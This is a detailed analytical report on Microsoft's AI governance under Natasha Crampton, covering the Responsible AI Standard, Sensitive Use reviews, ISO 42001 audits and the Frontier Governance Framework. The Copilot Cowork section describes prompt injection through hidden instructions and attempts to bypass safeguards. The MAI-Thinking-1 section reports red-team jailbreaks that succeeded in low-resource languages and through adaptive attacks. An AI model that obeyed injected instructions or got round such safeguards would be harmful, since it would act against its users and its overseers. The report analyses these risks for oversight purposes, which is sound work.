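# Natasha Crampton and Microsoft's governance of AI

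## Natasha Crampton's role and her views on regulation

Natasha Crampton is Microsoft's first Chief Responsible AI Officer. She heads the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's internal rules for AI, reviews the uses that could do the most harm, and takes part in public debate about AI law. She comes from Auckland, according to New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ. According to a speaker biography from the UN Global Compact, the UN's business initiative, she worked on copyright, privacy and internet safety at law firms in Australia and New Zealand, then spent seven years in Microsoft's subsidiaries there, helping heavily regulated customers move to the cloud. She then became lead counsel to Aether, Microsoft's advisory committee on responsible AI. She also joined the UN Secretary-General's 39-member advisory body on AI in a personal capacity. The body published its recommendations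 for international governance in September 2024.

Microsoft adopted six principles for AI in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Aether's researchers and engineers advised executives on what these principles meant in difficult cases. In 2019 the company added the Office of Responsible AI, led by Crampton, to set rules that product teams would have to follow. The first version of the company's internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, dates from the same year.

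Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes the groups above and below Crampton's office that share in governing AI. A Responsible AI Council holds quarterly oversight meetings under Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. Its members are corporate vice presidents from every part of the business, including sales and engineering. Each relies on division-level leaders to put policy changes into effect, and those leaders work with "responsible AI champions" in the product groups, who help teams apply the Standard daily. The executives who oversee the rules therefore include those whose products must follow them, which gives each division a sponsor for the rules and a say in how demanding they become. Crampton's office also reports regularly to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Microsoft describes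 the purpose of this reporting as visibility and wider discussion of strategy and risk, a more limited role than approving products.

Teresa Hutson, who then led the Trusted Technology Group, signed the foreword to the 2025 transparency report with Crampton, a sign that the group and Crampton's office work closely together. Crampton signed the 2026 foreword alone. By October 2026, Jenny Lay-Flurrie was signing posts in Microsoft's *Responsible AI* blog category as the group's vice president.

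### Why a company writes rules before the law does

Crampton gave the fullest statement of her argument in June 2022, when she published the second version of the Standard. Her argument starts from the point that agreeing a system should be fair does not tell an engineer what to build. Her example was speech recognition. In 2020 academic researchers found that speech-to-text products from several large companies, including Microsoft, made nearly twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers. Microsoft had by then held fairness as a principle for two years, but by her account its teams had not tested for enough of the ways people speak before release.

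She wrote that legislatures had not caught up with the particular risks of AI, and that a company releasing products in the meantime needed rules of its own. It should therefore break each principle down into goals specific enough to tell whether a team has met them, and publish the result so that others can criticize it. She did not intend these rules to replace legislation. Microsoft would continue to support new laws, she wrote, and its experience with its own rules would help lawmakers see what was workable.

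The complaint about principles and the point about timing are hard to dispute. But the company's own rules can do only so much in the meantime, because it can change them whenever it likes. When Microsoft rewrote the Standard in 2025–26, more than 80 people from over 30 teams took part, all of them employees by Microsoft's account. The new version may well be better, but it did not need a legislature's approval, and no outsider could have stopped it.

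The premise that law is slow has also become dated. Microsoft analyzed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws for the rewrite. The EU's AI Act has moved into enforcement, and several US states have their own laws in effect. In 2022 a company could say it wrote rules because nobody else had. By 2026 the complaint was that many governments were writing them at once, with different definitions and uncertain timetables.

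### The 2023 blueprint and what is left of it

Microsoft's most ambitious proposals for legislation came in between, in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, published in May 2023. Smith wrote the foreword and presented the document in Washington; its second half described the internal program that Crampton ran. The company made five proposals:

- Governments and companies should build on existing public frameworks, above all the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
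- The law should require "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid, so that people can always slow it or switch it off.
- New law should follow the layers of the technology, with separate duties for those who run applications, those who develop powerful models and those who operate the data centers.
- Companies should be more open about their systems, and academics should get access to computing power.
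- Governments and companies should form partnerships to use AI on social problems.

Licensing belonged to the third of these. A developer planning a highly capable model would notify the government before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, and have internal and outside experts test it. It could then deploy the model only with a license, and only in a licensed data center. The data center's operator would have to know who its customers were, much as a bank does. Microsoft wanted a new government agency to run the licensing system. This was a remarkable request from a company that expected to be both a model developer and a data center operator, because the government could have refused it a license.

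Microsoft sounded much less enthusiastic about regulation in 2026. In its discussion of regulatory trends, it reports a worry that overly broad or prescriptive rules could slow innovation, but also a worry that gaps in the law could undermine trust. It says that it wants to inform "practical and interoperable regulatory approaches". Neither that discussion nor Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the post in which Crampton introduced the report that September, mentions licenses or a new agency. This omission is weaker evidence of a changed position than a retraction would be, and Microsoft may simply have stopped pressing for something it thinks no legislature will pass. The omission is still notable because licensing was the blueprint's boldest idea.

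Other parts of the blueprint have lasted better. Microsoft still organizes its risk work under the four functions of the NIST framework (govern, map, measure and manage), and it has published three annual transparency reports. The layers survive in the rewritten Standard, which has separate requirements for models, platform services and applications, close to the division the blueprint recommended to lawmakers. The safety brakes survive in a different form. Microsoft lists reliable shutdown mechanisms among its security practices, and some of its agentic products, meaning AI that carries out tasks over several steps, request a person's approval before a sensitive action. Government experts can test Microsoft's models under voluntary agreements.

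Microsoft now reports imposing on itself many of the duties that it wanted the law to impose in 2023. The idea of a regulator who could refuse permission is no longer prominent, though it was the part that mattered most to the question of how far a company's rules constrain what it releases.

### Lessons from aviation and medicine

Crampton's office has looked to older fields for models that international AI rules could follow. In September 2024 Microsoft published a post by Smith and Crampton, *Global Governance: Goals and Lessons for AI*, to accompany a book of the same name. In the book, outside experts examine international institutions in civil aviation, nuclear energy, particle physics, climate science and finance.

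Aviation is the comparison that best fits what Microsoft wants. An airliner certified in one country has to land in many others, and airlines could not fly internationally if each country inspected the aircraft from scratch. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, governments agree on minimum standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. Each state writes the standards into its own law and certifies its own aircraft and crews. Other states must recognize those certificates if the issuing state meets the minimum standards. The agency audits how well states supervise their airlines, but only national regulators can ground a plane. Countries can likewise share standards for AI without sharing a regulator, and a product that satisfies one country's authorities should not have to be assessed from scratch in another.

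The comparison with aviation is useful, but it makes AI testing seem more mature than it is. Aviation standards rest on decades of accident investigation, and testing whether a wing can bear a load gives a clear result. Microsoft reports that its own researchers have found serious gaps in the validity of common AI tests, both in the metrics used in red teaming, where testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and in evaluations where one AI system grades another. Mutual recognition of certificates is worth having only if the tests behind them measure the right thing.

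For its second study, on testing, Microsoft consulted experts in eight fields: civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. It released the study in June 2025 as *AI Testing and Evaluation: Learnings from Science and Industry*, a podcast series with accompanying case studies.

Microsoft concluded from pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity that AI needs testing both before and after release, and that the tests must be rigorous, standardized and interpretable by those who rely on them. Before selling a new drug in the United States, a company must show in clinical trials that it is safe and effective for a stated condition. Because trials involve only hundreds or thousands of people, they miss rare harms, and regulators keep collecting reports after the drug is on sale. Software is released with undiscovered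 flaws, and its maker keeps issuing repairs as people attack it. A general-purpose AI model's failures can be grave enough to justify a trial before release, but the model has no single stated use to test, and its maker may alter it a month later. In the 2026 report, the company likewise describes a move from one-off assessments toward continuous governance.

The lesson about method is sensible, but drug trials have force because the Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market if the results are poor. That approval is effectively a license, and a company that adopts the trials without it is following only the less demanding part of the example.

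### Standards that cross borders

Crampton argued for international standards in September 2026, starting from the way AI systems now connect to each other. An agent may run on one company's model, call a second company's tool and change records held by a third. If each company keeps logs in a different format, nobody can reconstruct what happened when something goes wrong. Microsoft is therefore working with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording software behavior, on ways to follow an agent's actions from start to finish.

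Crampton also argues that nobody can judge progress if every organization measures AI risk differently. For example, a claim that one chatbot resists manipulation better than another means little unless both were tested the same way. Microsoft is helping MLCommons, an industry and academic benchmarking group, build such tests. It also joined an informal task force, led by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, on a second version of the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework. Companies use the framework to describe their risk management in a common format, so that officials in several countries can read one account instead of many.

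Crampton takes the same position in her writing on the EU AI Act. The act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, places heavy duties on high-risk uses, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. In a January 2025 post, *Innovating in line with the European Union's AI Act*, she described how Microsoft was preparing for the first bans, which took effect that February, by reviewing its existing systems and adjusting its internal policies and customer terms. She stressed that the supplier of an AI system and the business that uses it share responsibility for compliance. She asked regulators to apply the act efficiently and in a way compatible with practice elsewhere, but did not ask for its repeal or delay. Microsoft has since released a model under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

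That is the position of a company that has accepted the law and now wants it to be predictable. It leaves open how strict a common standard should be. If governments agreed on one, whether strict or weak, Microsoft would avoid the cost of complying with thirty different ones.

### AI sovereignty

Many governments now demand AI under their own control, which is in tension with shared standards. Crampton addressed this demand in an interview in July 2026, on the sidelines of the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva. Euronews' *‘AI sovereignty doesn’t mean doing it alone,’ says Microsoft's AI responsibility chief* (2026) gives her answer in its headline. Allen (2026) summarized the interview for a trade audience in *Microsoft’s AI Sovereignty Model Could Shape the Future of Government AI*. According to Allen, she thinks countries should use the best technology available anywhere and adapt it to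 their own laws, languages and values, while keeping control over how it is deployed and governed. She also warned that the existing digital divide could become a worse AI divide, and said that a system is far more valuable when it understands a language and its culture than when it merely translates from English.

Microsoft reports that it is funding data and models for underrepresented languages in Europe and Africa, and that it helped launch PazaBench, a public ranking of speech recognition systems that initially covers 39 African languages. Governments worried about AI working badly for their citizens would have reason to be interested in this work.

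Microsoft's emphasis on language, culture and values offers little to a government worried about who can give orders to its supplier. Chang (2026), in *Microsoft promotes AI sovereignty through local data*, contrasted that emphasis with a warning from Stanford about US jurisdiction. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid legal order can require an American provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, told a French senator's inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent, though he added that this had not happened. A model's fluency in Swahili or French does not change who can demand the data. Allen calls Crampton's position clever for Microsoft because it lets the company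 tell governments that they can buy from it and remain sovereign. That claim is plausible with respect to culture, but Carniaux's testimony counts against it with respect to legal control.

### Who gains from the rules

Critics have long suspected that Microsoft favors regulation because it can afford to comply, and they made this charge most sharply about licensing. In June 2023 the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that licenses for AI models would be unworkable, since the cost of training a given model keeps falling, and would concentrate the market in a few companies. Microsoft was an obvious candidate to be one of them. It rents out data centers, and its own proposal would have required a new competitor to have a license for its model and space in a licensed data center.

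The design of Microsoft's proposed license was part of its reply. The license would have covered only highly capable models, so a small firm building an application on one would not have needed it. The blueprint also proposed public computing resources for academics. In 2026 Crampton argues more generally that governing AI is too big a task for any one company, and says Microsoft wants to make good practice easier for others. The company has released some of its testing tools as open source, including ASSERT, which turns a written description of how a system should behave into tests a developer can run.

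The narrow scope is a fair answer to concerns about small application developers. But it does not help a company that wants to build its own frontier model, which is the kind of competitor Microsoft would have most reason to fear.

The objection is weaker when rules are uniform. A patchwork of national rules probably hurts a start-up with ten employees more than Microsoft, because only Microsoft could pay people to read more than 100 laws. A single standard would help both. Microsoft's advantage comes earlier, from helping to write the standard. The company is a founding member of the Appia Foundation, which develops common specifications for checking that AI products meet requirements, and it contributes to the technical guidelines of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. It is also, in Microsoft's words, "one of the few companies" certified across a broad portfolio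 under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages AI. An auditor who grants that certificate examines the company's processes but does not establish that any particular model is safe. If governments and large customers come to accept such certificates as sufficient proof, Microsoft will already hold them, while its competitors will still be working toward a standard that Microsoft helped to shape.

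## The Responsible AI Standard and how Microsoft applies it

The second version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022) remains the most detailed public account of what the company requires of its engineers. A core group of more than 30 people, including research scientists, lawyers and designers, wrote it, according to a later Microsoft reference guide.

The group divided the company's six principles into 17 goals: five for accountability, three each for transparency, fairness, and reliability and safety, two for privacy and security, and one for inclusiveness. Fourteen of the goals have 87 numbered requirements in total, many of which oblige a team to do something and record the result. For the other three, which cover privacy, security and inclusiveness, teams follow Microsoft's existing policies. Nine goals apply to every AI system, and whether the rest apply depends on the product.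 Goal F2, for example, applies only if a system's outputs directly affect who gets things like loans, jobs, housing or health care.

### From the first idea to release

Goal A1 is the Impact Assessment, which a team completes before development starts. In the template that Microsoft (2022) released with the Standard, the team describes each intended use separately and lists the people it could affect, with the possible benefits and harms to each. It also rates how much control people will have, on a scale from responding to alerts to approving every output. The team must then get the approvals its division requires. At a minimum, the product manager confirms that the document is complete. The team must update the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds a use, and before each new release stage.

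Crampton's Office of Responsible AI becomes involved at goal A2. The team considers whether use or misuse of the system could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. If so, the system is a Sensitive Use, and the team must report it to the Office, which can add requirements. The team also checks a list of Restricted Uses. Microsoft states in its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* that the Office defines these uses and that they carry specific limits, typically on development or deployment. The weak point is that teams classify their own products, so a team that underestimates what its system could do may never contact the Office, although it has to repeat the check every year.

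Under goal A3, the team must show that the system is fit for purpose, meaning that it solves the problem it is supposed to solve. The team defines the problem, sets "Responsible Release Criteria" for performance and types of error, and tests the system against them. Other goals add criteria, such as an acceptable error rate or a maximum gap in performance between demographic groups. Microsoft leaves the numbers to the team, which is sensible because a spelling checker can tolerate more errors than a medical tool. But it also means that the people who want to ship the product propose the standard it has to meet.

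The team also records how long it would take to withdraw the system or turn off a feature everywhere. It has to tell customers what the product can do, what it is for and where it fails. For a platform service that outside customers build on, it does this in a Transparency Note. Microsoft counted 33 of these in its 2024 transparency report, and since January 2026 it has also published 20 "cards" that describe applications and platform services in a similar way.

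What happens when a system falls short depends on which requirement it misses:

| Requirement | Situation | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| A5.7 and T1.6 | The system misses its criteria for human oversight or for intelligibility | The team consults its reviewers, and the Office for a Sensitive Use, and writes a plan to manage the gap |
| F1.6 to F1.9 | The system works less well for some groups | The team reassesses the design, records any justifiable reasons for the remaining gap and informs customers |
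| RS1.8 | The system cannot meet its reliability criteria | The team reassesses the intended uses and updates the documentation |
| RS3.4 | A Sensitive Use with extra quality requirements misses its criteria | The Office reviews the results and decides how to proceed |
| A3.7 | Evidence does not support an intended use, or refutes it | The team withdraws the use and informs customers, closes the gap or discontinues the system |

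A5.7 matters most to whether the Standard constrains Microsoft. Goal A5 concerns whether people can understand a system's behavior and interrupt it when necessary, and the team tests this on a near-release version. If the system fails, A5.7 requires the team to work out with its reviewers "how the gap will be managed until it can be closed", but it doesn't require them to stop the launch. A team could therefore ship a product that its operators struggle to interrupt, provided it had consulted the right people and documented a plan. Reviewers may well reject a weak plan, and a division may have stricter rules of its own. Still, the risk of a flawed product being released is real, since Bing Chat and Copilot Designer both drew public complaints after Microsoft released them under this version of the Standard.

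### Emotion recognition in Azure Face

Azure Face is a cloud service that other companies build into their software to analyze faces. Until 2022, a customer could send it a photograph and receive scores for emotions such as anger or happiness. When Microsoft launched the second version of the Standard, it announced that it was retiring this capability to comply with the new rules.

Under goal A3, a good result on an accuracy test would not have been enough to justify keeping the emotion recognition feature. Requirement A3.2 obliges a team to analyze how well each model's inputs and outputs represent the intended concepts. Here the input is a picture of a facial expression, and the concept is what the person feels. People frown when they concentrate and smile when they are embarrassed, so expressions are a poor guide to feelings. The output is a label such as "sadness", and Microsoft reported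 that experts inside and outside the company had pointed to a lack of scientific consensus on what "emotions" are. A model could therefore match the labels people gave its training photographs almost perfectly and still give a customer no reliable information about anyone's feelings.

A3.2 also covers how far a model's results generalize beyond the data used to train and test it. The experts doubted that inferences about emotion generalized across uses, regions and demographic groups. They also raised privacy concerns, which fall under a different goal. Given this evidence, Microsoft had little choice under A3.7. Scientists had not agreed on a definition of emotion, and more engineering could not resolve that, so the company withdrew the use.

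At the same time, Microsoft retired the tools that inferred gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. The argument about validity is much weaker for some of these attributes, such as facial hair, because there is no serious dispute about what they are. Sarah Bird, then a product manager in Microsoft's Azure AI group, gave another reason in a companion post: customers could use such attributes to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

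Microsoft had promised to end "open-ended API access", meaning general access for outside developers, but Bird wrote that the company would keep using the technology in controlled accessibility settings, such as Seeing AI, its app that describes the world aloud to blind people. The exception is defensible because the benefit there is larger and misuse is easier to control. But the scientific objection still applies. If a face is unreliable evidence of a feeling, someone who cannot see the face is less able than most people to notice the error.

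Even with that exception, Azure Face is the clearest public example of Microsoft giving something up because of the Standard. The company removed features that customers were already using, and outsiders can check its stated reason against a published requirement.

### Synthetic voices and speech recognition

Microsoft restricts products more often than it withdraws them. Custom Neural Voice, another Azure service, can produce a synthetic voice that sounds nearly identical to a real speaker's. AT&T used it to let shoppers talk to Bugs Bunny, and the insurer Progressive used it for Flo, the character in its advertisements. A voice that realistic would also be useful for fraud. After a Sensitive Uses review, Microsoft kept the service but put it under Limited Access, a policy that offers some AI services only to approved customers for approved uses. It defined the acceptable uses in a Transparency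 Note and a code of conduct, and added technical controls to help ensure that the speaker takes part in creating the voice. It then announced similar limits for facial recognition. Limited Access can prevent a good deal of harm, but only if Microsoft is willing to turn away paying customers.

Goal F1, on fairness in quality of service, follows the steps Microsoft took to repair its speech recognition in response to a 2020 study. In that study, Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford measured average word error rates of 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers across five companies' services. Microsoft then hired a sociolinguist and tried to collect speech from a wider range of people.

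Under F1, a team should do that work before release. It identifies groups that may get worse service, including groups defined by several factors, such as older women with a particular regional accent. It checks whether its data represents them, sets a target for the largest acceptable gap, tests the system against that target and reassesses the design if the gap is too wide. Because the team picks the target, F1 would not have prohibited an error rate twice as high for Black speakers. If followed properly, it would have required Microsoft to look for the difference before outsiders found it, and to tell customers about any excessive gap that remained.

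### The 2026 rewrite

Microsoft wrote version 2 before ChatGPT appeared, for definable systems with a list of intended uses. It added requirements for generative AI in 2023, and guidance on memory, agents and other new capabilities in 2024 and 2025. The 2025–26 rewrite brings this material into one structure.

The new Standard has a Developer Chapter for the AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for particular customers, and a Deployer Chapter for other companies' AI applications that Microsoft uses internally or offers through its own websites and products. A deploying team reviews the original developer's documentation, assesses the risks in its own setting and monitors the application after launch. According to Microsoft, a deployment in a restricted category cannot proceed, which is a firmer rule than A5.7. For other deployments, the team reduces the risks as appropriate,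 then documents the remaining risk and its reasons for going ahead. This is much closer to the old approach of managing a gap.

In the Developer Chapter, models, platform services and applications each have core requirements that always apply. The first is to "know" the technology, which means working out whether any of its capabilities or uses call for extra precautions. Those precautions are set out in scenario requirements for areas such as agents and frontier models. The requirements for frontier models match the company's separate Frontier Governance Framework. This design lets Crampton's office change the requirements for one scenario quickly, without revising the whole rulebook. The office can change the requirements for agents if a new kind of agent creates a new danger, but it could also relax them just as quickly.

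The Sensitive Interactions Policy is a set of scenario requirements for chatbots that hold open-ended conversations, remember their users and adapt to them over time. Teams must use techniques that prevent a chatbot from behaving as if it were human, and set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement. The policy gives young people stronger protection. It is a useful test of the new structure because Microsoft also has a commercial interest in products that people like talking to, which probably include warm, attentive chatbots that remember a user's troubles.

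It is hard to judge how strict the policy is in practice, because Microsoft does not appear to have published the new Standard. The company still promotes the Standard on its website, in *Principles and approach*, and has described the new chapters and given examples, but these don't show the full requirements. For example, A5.7 in the public version 2 allows a release to go ahead with a plan, and nobody outside the company can tell whether Microsoft kept, tightened or removed that clause in the rewrite. In 2022 Crampton presented publication as a way of inviting criticism, and the rewrite is a step backward in that respect.

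### What Microsoft reports about its reviews

Microsoft has processed more than 1,900 Sensitive Use submissions since 2019. More than 450 of them, roughly a quarter, came between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30 percent of that year's cases involved agentic AI or similar autonomy, and nearly 30 percent were custom systems for customers. A summary page of Microsoft's 2026 report presents the agentic figure as a share of generative AI reviews, but the detailed section makes clear that it is a share of Sensitive Use cases.

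The generative AI reviews are a broader check before release. Teams submitted nearly 2,500 cases over the same period. An employee answers a few factual questions about the product, and software then assigns requirements based on the product's apparent risk. This is a reasonable way to handle so many launches, but the cases were not all investigated in equal depth.

Microsoft's account of release decisions in its 2026 report does not include how many cases ended in a refusal, a change to the product or a delay, which would be the most useful numbers for judging how far the rules constrain the company. The headline figures from the two earlier reports also describe the cases submitted for review, not their outcomes. Nearly 70 percent of Sensitive Use cases in 2023 concerned generative AI, according to Maginative's *Microsoft Releases First Annual Responsible AI Transparency Report*, and the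 technology news site DIGIT put the share at 77 percent for 2024.

*Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the work of Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team as "hands-on counseling". That counseling may well be good. Early advice can improve a product more than a refusal at the end, and some teams probably drop a bad idea before they submit it, so a low refusal rate would not prove that the process was weak. But Microsoft could at least separate the cases that went ahead unchanged from those that went ahead with conditions. The records should not be hard to find, since the company introduced an internal tool to centralize the documentation for these reviews.

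### Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork is an agent that carries out office tasks in Microsoft 365, such as sending emails and arranging meetings. It underwent a Sensitive Use review because it can act for the user. The Sensitive Uses team and Microsoft's AI Red Team identified several main risks. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. A user might try to get the agent to bypass its safeguards. The agent might also produce harmful content or do the task badly.

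The product team tested for these problems and added protections to those already in Microsoft 365. Cowork can access only data that its user can already access. It flags suspected injection attempts and refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. It also asks for approval before it sends or modifies content, but does not have to if the user gave permission in the original instructions. Although this exception is convenient, a broadly worded request could remove the check when a hidden instruction makes it most valuable.

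Microsoft reports that the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to these risks while maintaining performance. It gives no numbers and does not explain what the resistance was higher than, so a customer cannot tell whether one injection attempt in ten succeeds or one in ten thousand. For its image generator MAI-Image-2, the company at least disclosed that people reviewed more than 2,000 generated images, although it described the number of potentially harmful ones only as very small.

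Cowork reached early users in March 2026 and became generally available in June. The phased release gave Microsoft a chance to find faults while fewer people were exposed to them. The case study is good evidence that the product had safeguards when it launched, but much weaker evidence of how much the review influenced them, because Microsoft does not say which safeguards the reviewers insisted on or whether the product team would have added them anyway.

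### What an ISO 42001 audit covers

ISO 42001 certification involves an outside auditor, unlike the reviews described so far. Microsoft lists nine certified products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and Copilot Health. For these, the auditor examines whether the company has an AI policy, gives named people responsibility for it, assesses risks and impacts, keeps records, and corrects the problems it finds.

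This is a worthwhile check on whether Microsoft follows its own procedures. Internal rules are easy to ignore when a deadline approaches, and an auditor who asks for Impact Assessments will notice if teams have stopped writing them. But ISO 42001 sets no maximum error rate for a chatbot and no minimum resistance to prompt injection. If a team missed its criteria and wrote the kind of plan A5.7 requires, an auditor could confirm that the plan existed and that the right people had seen it. Microsoft would still decide whether the product was ready for release. The auditor might also see records of cases that Crampton's office had turned down, but ISO 42001 doesn't require the company to publish how many there were.

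## How Microsoft governs its most capable models

Most of the Standard concerns what a product is for and whom it could affect. But some of the gravest risks come from what a model can do, such as helping someone build a weapon, whatever product it is used in. Microsoft manages these risks under a separate policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

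### From pledges to a framework

The framework grew out of promises to governments. In July 2023 Microsoft was one of seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Microsoft (2023) also published a longer list of its own. In it, the company promised to write a safety plan before training any highly capable model, and to have outside experts test such a model for dangerous capabilities before release. It also promised to work with other leading developers on safety testing standards. Later that month it founded the Frontier Model Forum with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

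In May 2024, Microsoft and fifteen other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a framework defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Microsoft published its framework in February 2025 and revised it a year later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, counts it among twelve such policies.

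### From benchmark scores to a release decision

An example helps explain the current version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from February 2026. Suppose Microsoft trains a very large model and finds that it can complete several days' worth of general work without help.

The framework covers this model if it falls under the frontier rules in the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act or New York's RAISE Act. These laws rely heavily on how much computation went into training. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", while the state laws set their threshold at 10²⁶. This model is above both thresholds.

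Microsoft then runs a leading indicator assessment, a first screen that uses general benchmarks in reasoning, science and mathematics, long documents, spatial understanding, planning and tool use, and software engineering. Microsoft regards these general skills as precursors to dangerous abilities, which the screen does not test directly. The company runs the screen during and after pre-training (the initial training on a large body of data), after the further training that shapes the model's behavior, and before deployment. It repeats the screen at least every six months because new tools and fine-tuning can make an existing model more capable.

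A benchmark qualifies only if the best models typically score below 70 percent on it, so Microsoft has to keep finding harder ones. For example, the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, can no longer be used to distinguish frontier models from merely good ones. Microsoft's own medium-sized reasoning model scored 97 percent on it, according to Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026).

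If the model in the example shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft moves on to a deeper capability assessment, in which testers try to find out what the model can do at its best. They may fine-tune it for the task, connect it to tools or have several copies work together, and they should allow for the resources a real attacker would have. They record their assumptions and any doubts about the tests. Experts inside Microsoft who are independent of the development team decide whether to bring in outsiders.

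The result is a rating for each tracked high-risk capability, an ability that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. There are five of these, and Microsoft has defined levels for three:

| Rating | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Offensive cyberoperations | Advanced autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives only information that is already public | Helps gather public information but cannot plan or execute an attack | Completes a few basic tasks, such as software work that takes a person under an hour |
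| Medium | Gives an expert some help with a known threat | Partly automates simple attacks, such as phishing, for a low-skilled attacker | Completes software work of a few hours, but needs a person when complex errors arise |
| High | Gives meaningful help to an expert with a novel threat, or to a medium-skilled person with a known one | Gives meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks to a low-to-medium-skilled attacker | Completes several days' worth of general work and corrects complex errors, or does the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level |
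| Critical | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or greatly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person using a known one | Helps a low-skilled attacker exploit major vulnerabilities, or lets a well-resourced expert attack hardened targets | Fully automates AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labor |

The model in the example rates high on advanced autonomy, so Microsoft has to add protections before release. It must secure the model against most cybercrime groups and insiders, for example by encrypting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and restricting access to them. It also applies safety measures, which can include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for abuse and releasing the model to trusted users first. Microsoft then tests the model again, and the rating must fall to low or medium. Microsoft promises that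 if it cannot reduce a risk enough, it will pause development and deployment until it can.

This procedure works better for weapons than for autonomy. A model that reliably refuses to discuss nerve agents gives a would-be poisoner much less help. But the ability to work alone for days is what makes an autonomous model valuable, so Microsoft cannot train it away without ruining the product. Microsoft could instead require a person to approve important steps, then argue that the whole system deserves a medium rating even though the model has not changed. The framework leaves room for this argument because testers may take the safeguards around a model into account. The published text does not settle whether Microsoft would accept it, which is probably the most important question about how the framework treats agents.

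Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. They receive the ratings from before and after mitigation, and a recommendation with arguments that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh it and that the safeguards are adequate. Microsoft also promises to publish the model's risk classification.

Crampton's formal role is limited. As Chief Responsible AI Officer, she reviews changes to the company's practices under the framework before they take effect. She can therefore object to proposals to weaken the rules, but the framework does not give her a veto. She may also be one of the officers or delegates who decide on releases, but Microsoft does not name them.

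### MAI-Thinking-1

MAI-Thinking-1 is a good case to check against this procedure because Microsoft trained it from scratch. The company offered it to selected customers in June 2026 and opened a public preview in August. The technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* and the 2026 transparency report give no rating for any of the five capabilities.

The company's red teamers tested the model's safety in more than 2,170 scenarios across 25 policy categories, usually pressing it for five to ten turns of conversation. Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside vendors did further testing. Testers found that in Yoruba, Khmer and several other languages, the model would produce content that it reliably refused to produce in English. Microsoft AI added training data in those languages and reported closing a significant part of the gap.

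The published tests mostly measured whether the model would refuse. Microsoft AI left structured evaluations of dangerous capabilities "out of scope for this release". Those evaluations would measure how much help an attacker could get when the model fails to refuse. In the company's own tests, attacks that adapt to the model's answers succeeded 26.8 percent of the time, about the same rate as against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The internal red teamers also did not test agentic tool use, although the company had trained the model to write software with tools. The 2026 transparency report lists agentic risks among those the developers set out to measure, but it gives no results for them.

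The most likely explanation for the missing ratings is that the framework did not apply to the model. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation at six operations per active parameter per token, or piece of text, in the training data. With about 35 billion active parameters and 33.5 trillion tokens, that comes to roughly 7 × 10²⁴ operations, below the EU threshold and far below the American ones. Reinforcement learning added more operations, which could have pushed the total past the EU threshold. If the model was out of scope, Microsoft did not breach the framework by leaving out the ratings, but the case provides no evidence that the framework works.

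This release is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's 2023 pledge to have outsiders test any "new and highly capable" model it trained itself for dangerous capabilities. Vendors did some testing, and the independent work included cyber misuse, so Microsoft partly kept the pledge. It could also argue that a medium-sized model is not highly capable. That argument is fair for a model that trails the leaders, but it is hard to square with Microsoft's description of the model as among the strongest in its class.

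### Thresholds without numbers

The ratings depend heavily on words such as "some" and "meaningful". Suppose a group of biology graduates plans a dangerous experiment 20 percent better with a model than without it. One tester might call that meaningful help and another might not, and that judgment could determine whether the model needs extra protections. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds by arguing that the science of testing is young and models differ. This is reasonable, since a precise number attached to a poor test would give false confidence. But qualitative thresholds leave a lot of discretion to the people who assign the rating and make their decision hard for an outsider to challenge.

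Testers may also consider how much a model adds to tools that are already available, including models that anyone can download. A model that adds nothing to what is free on the internet probably does little extra harm. But if another developer releases a model that helps with cyberattacks, Microsoft could then give its own model a lower risk rating than it would have before that release.

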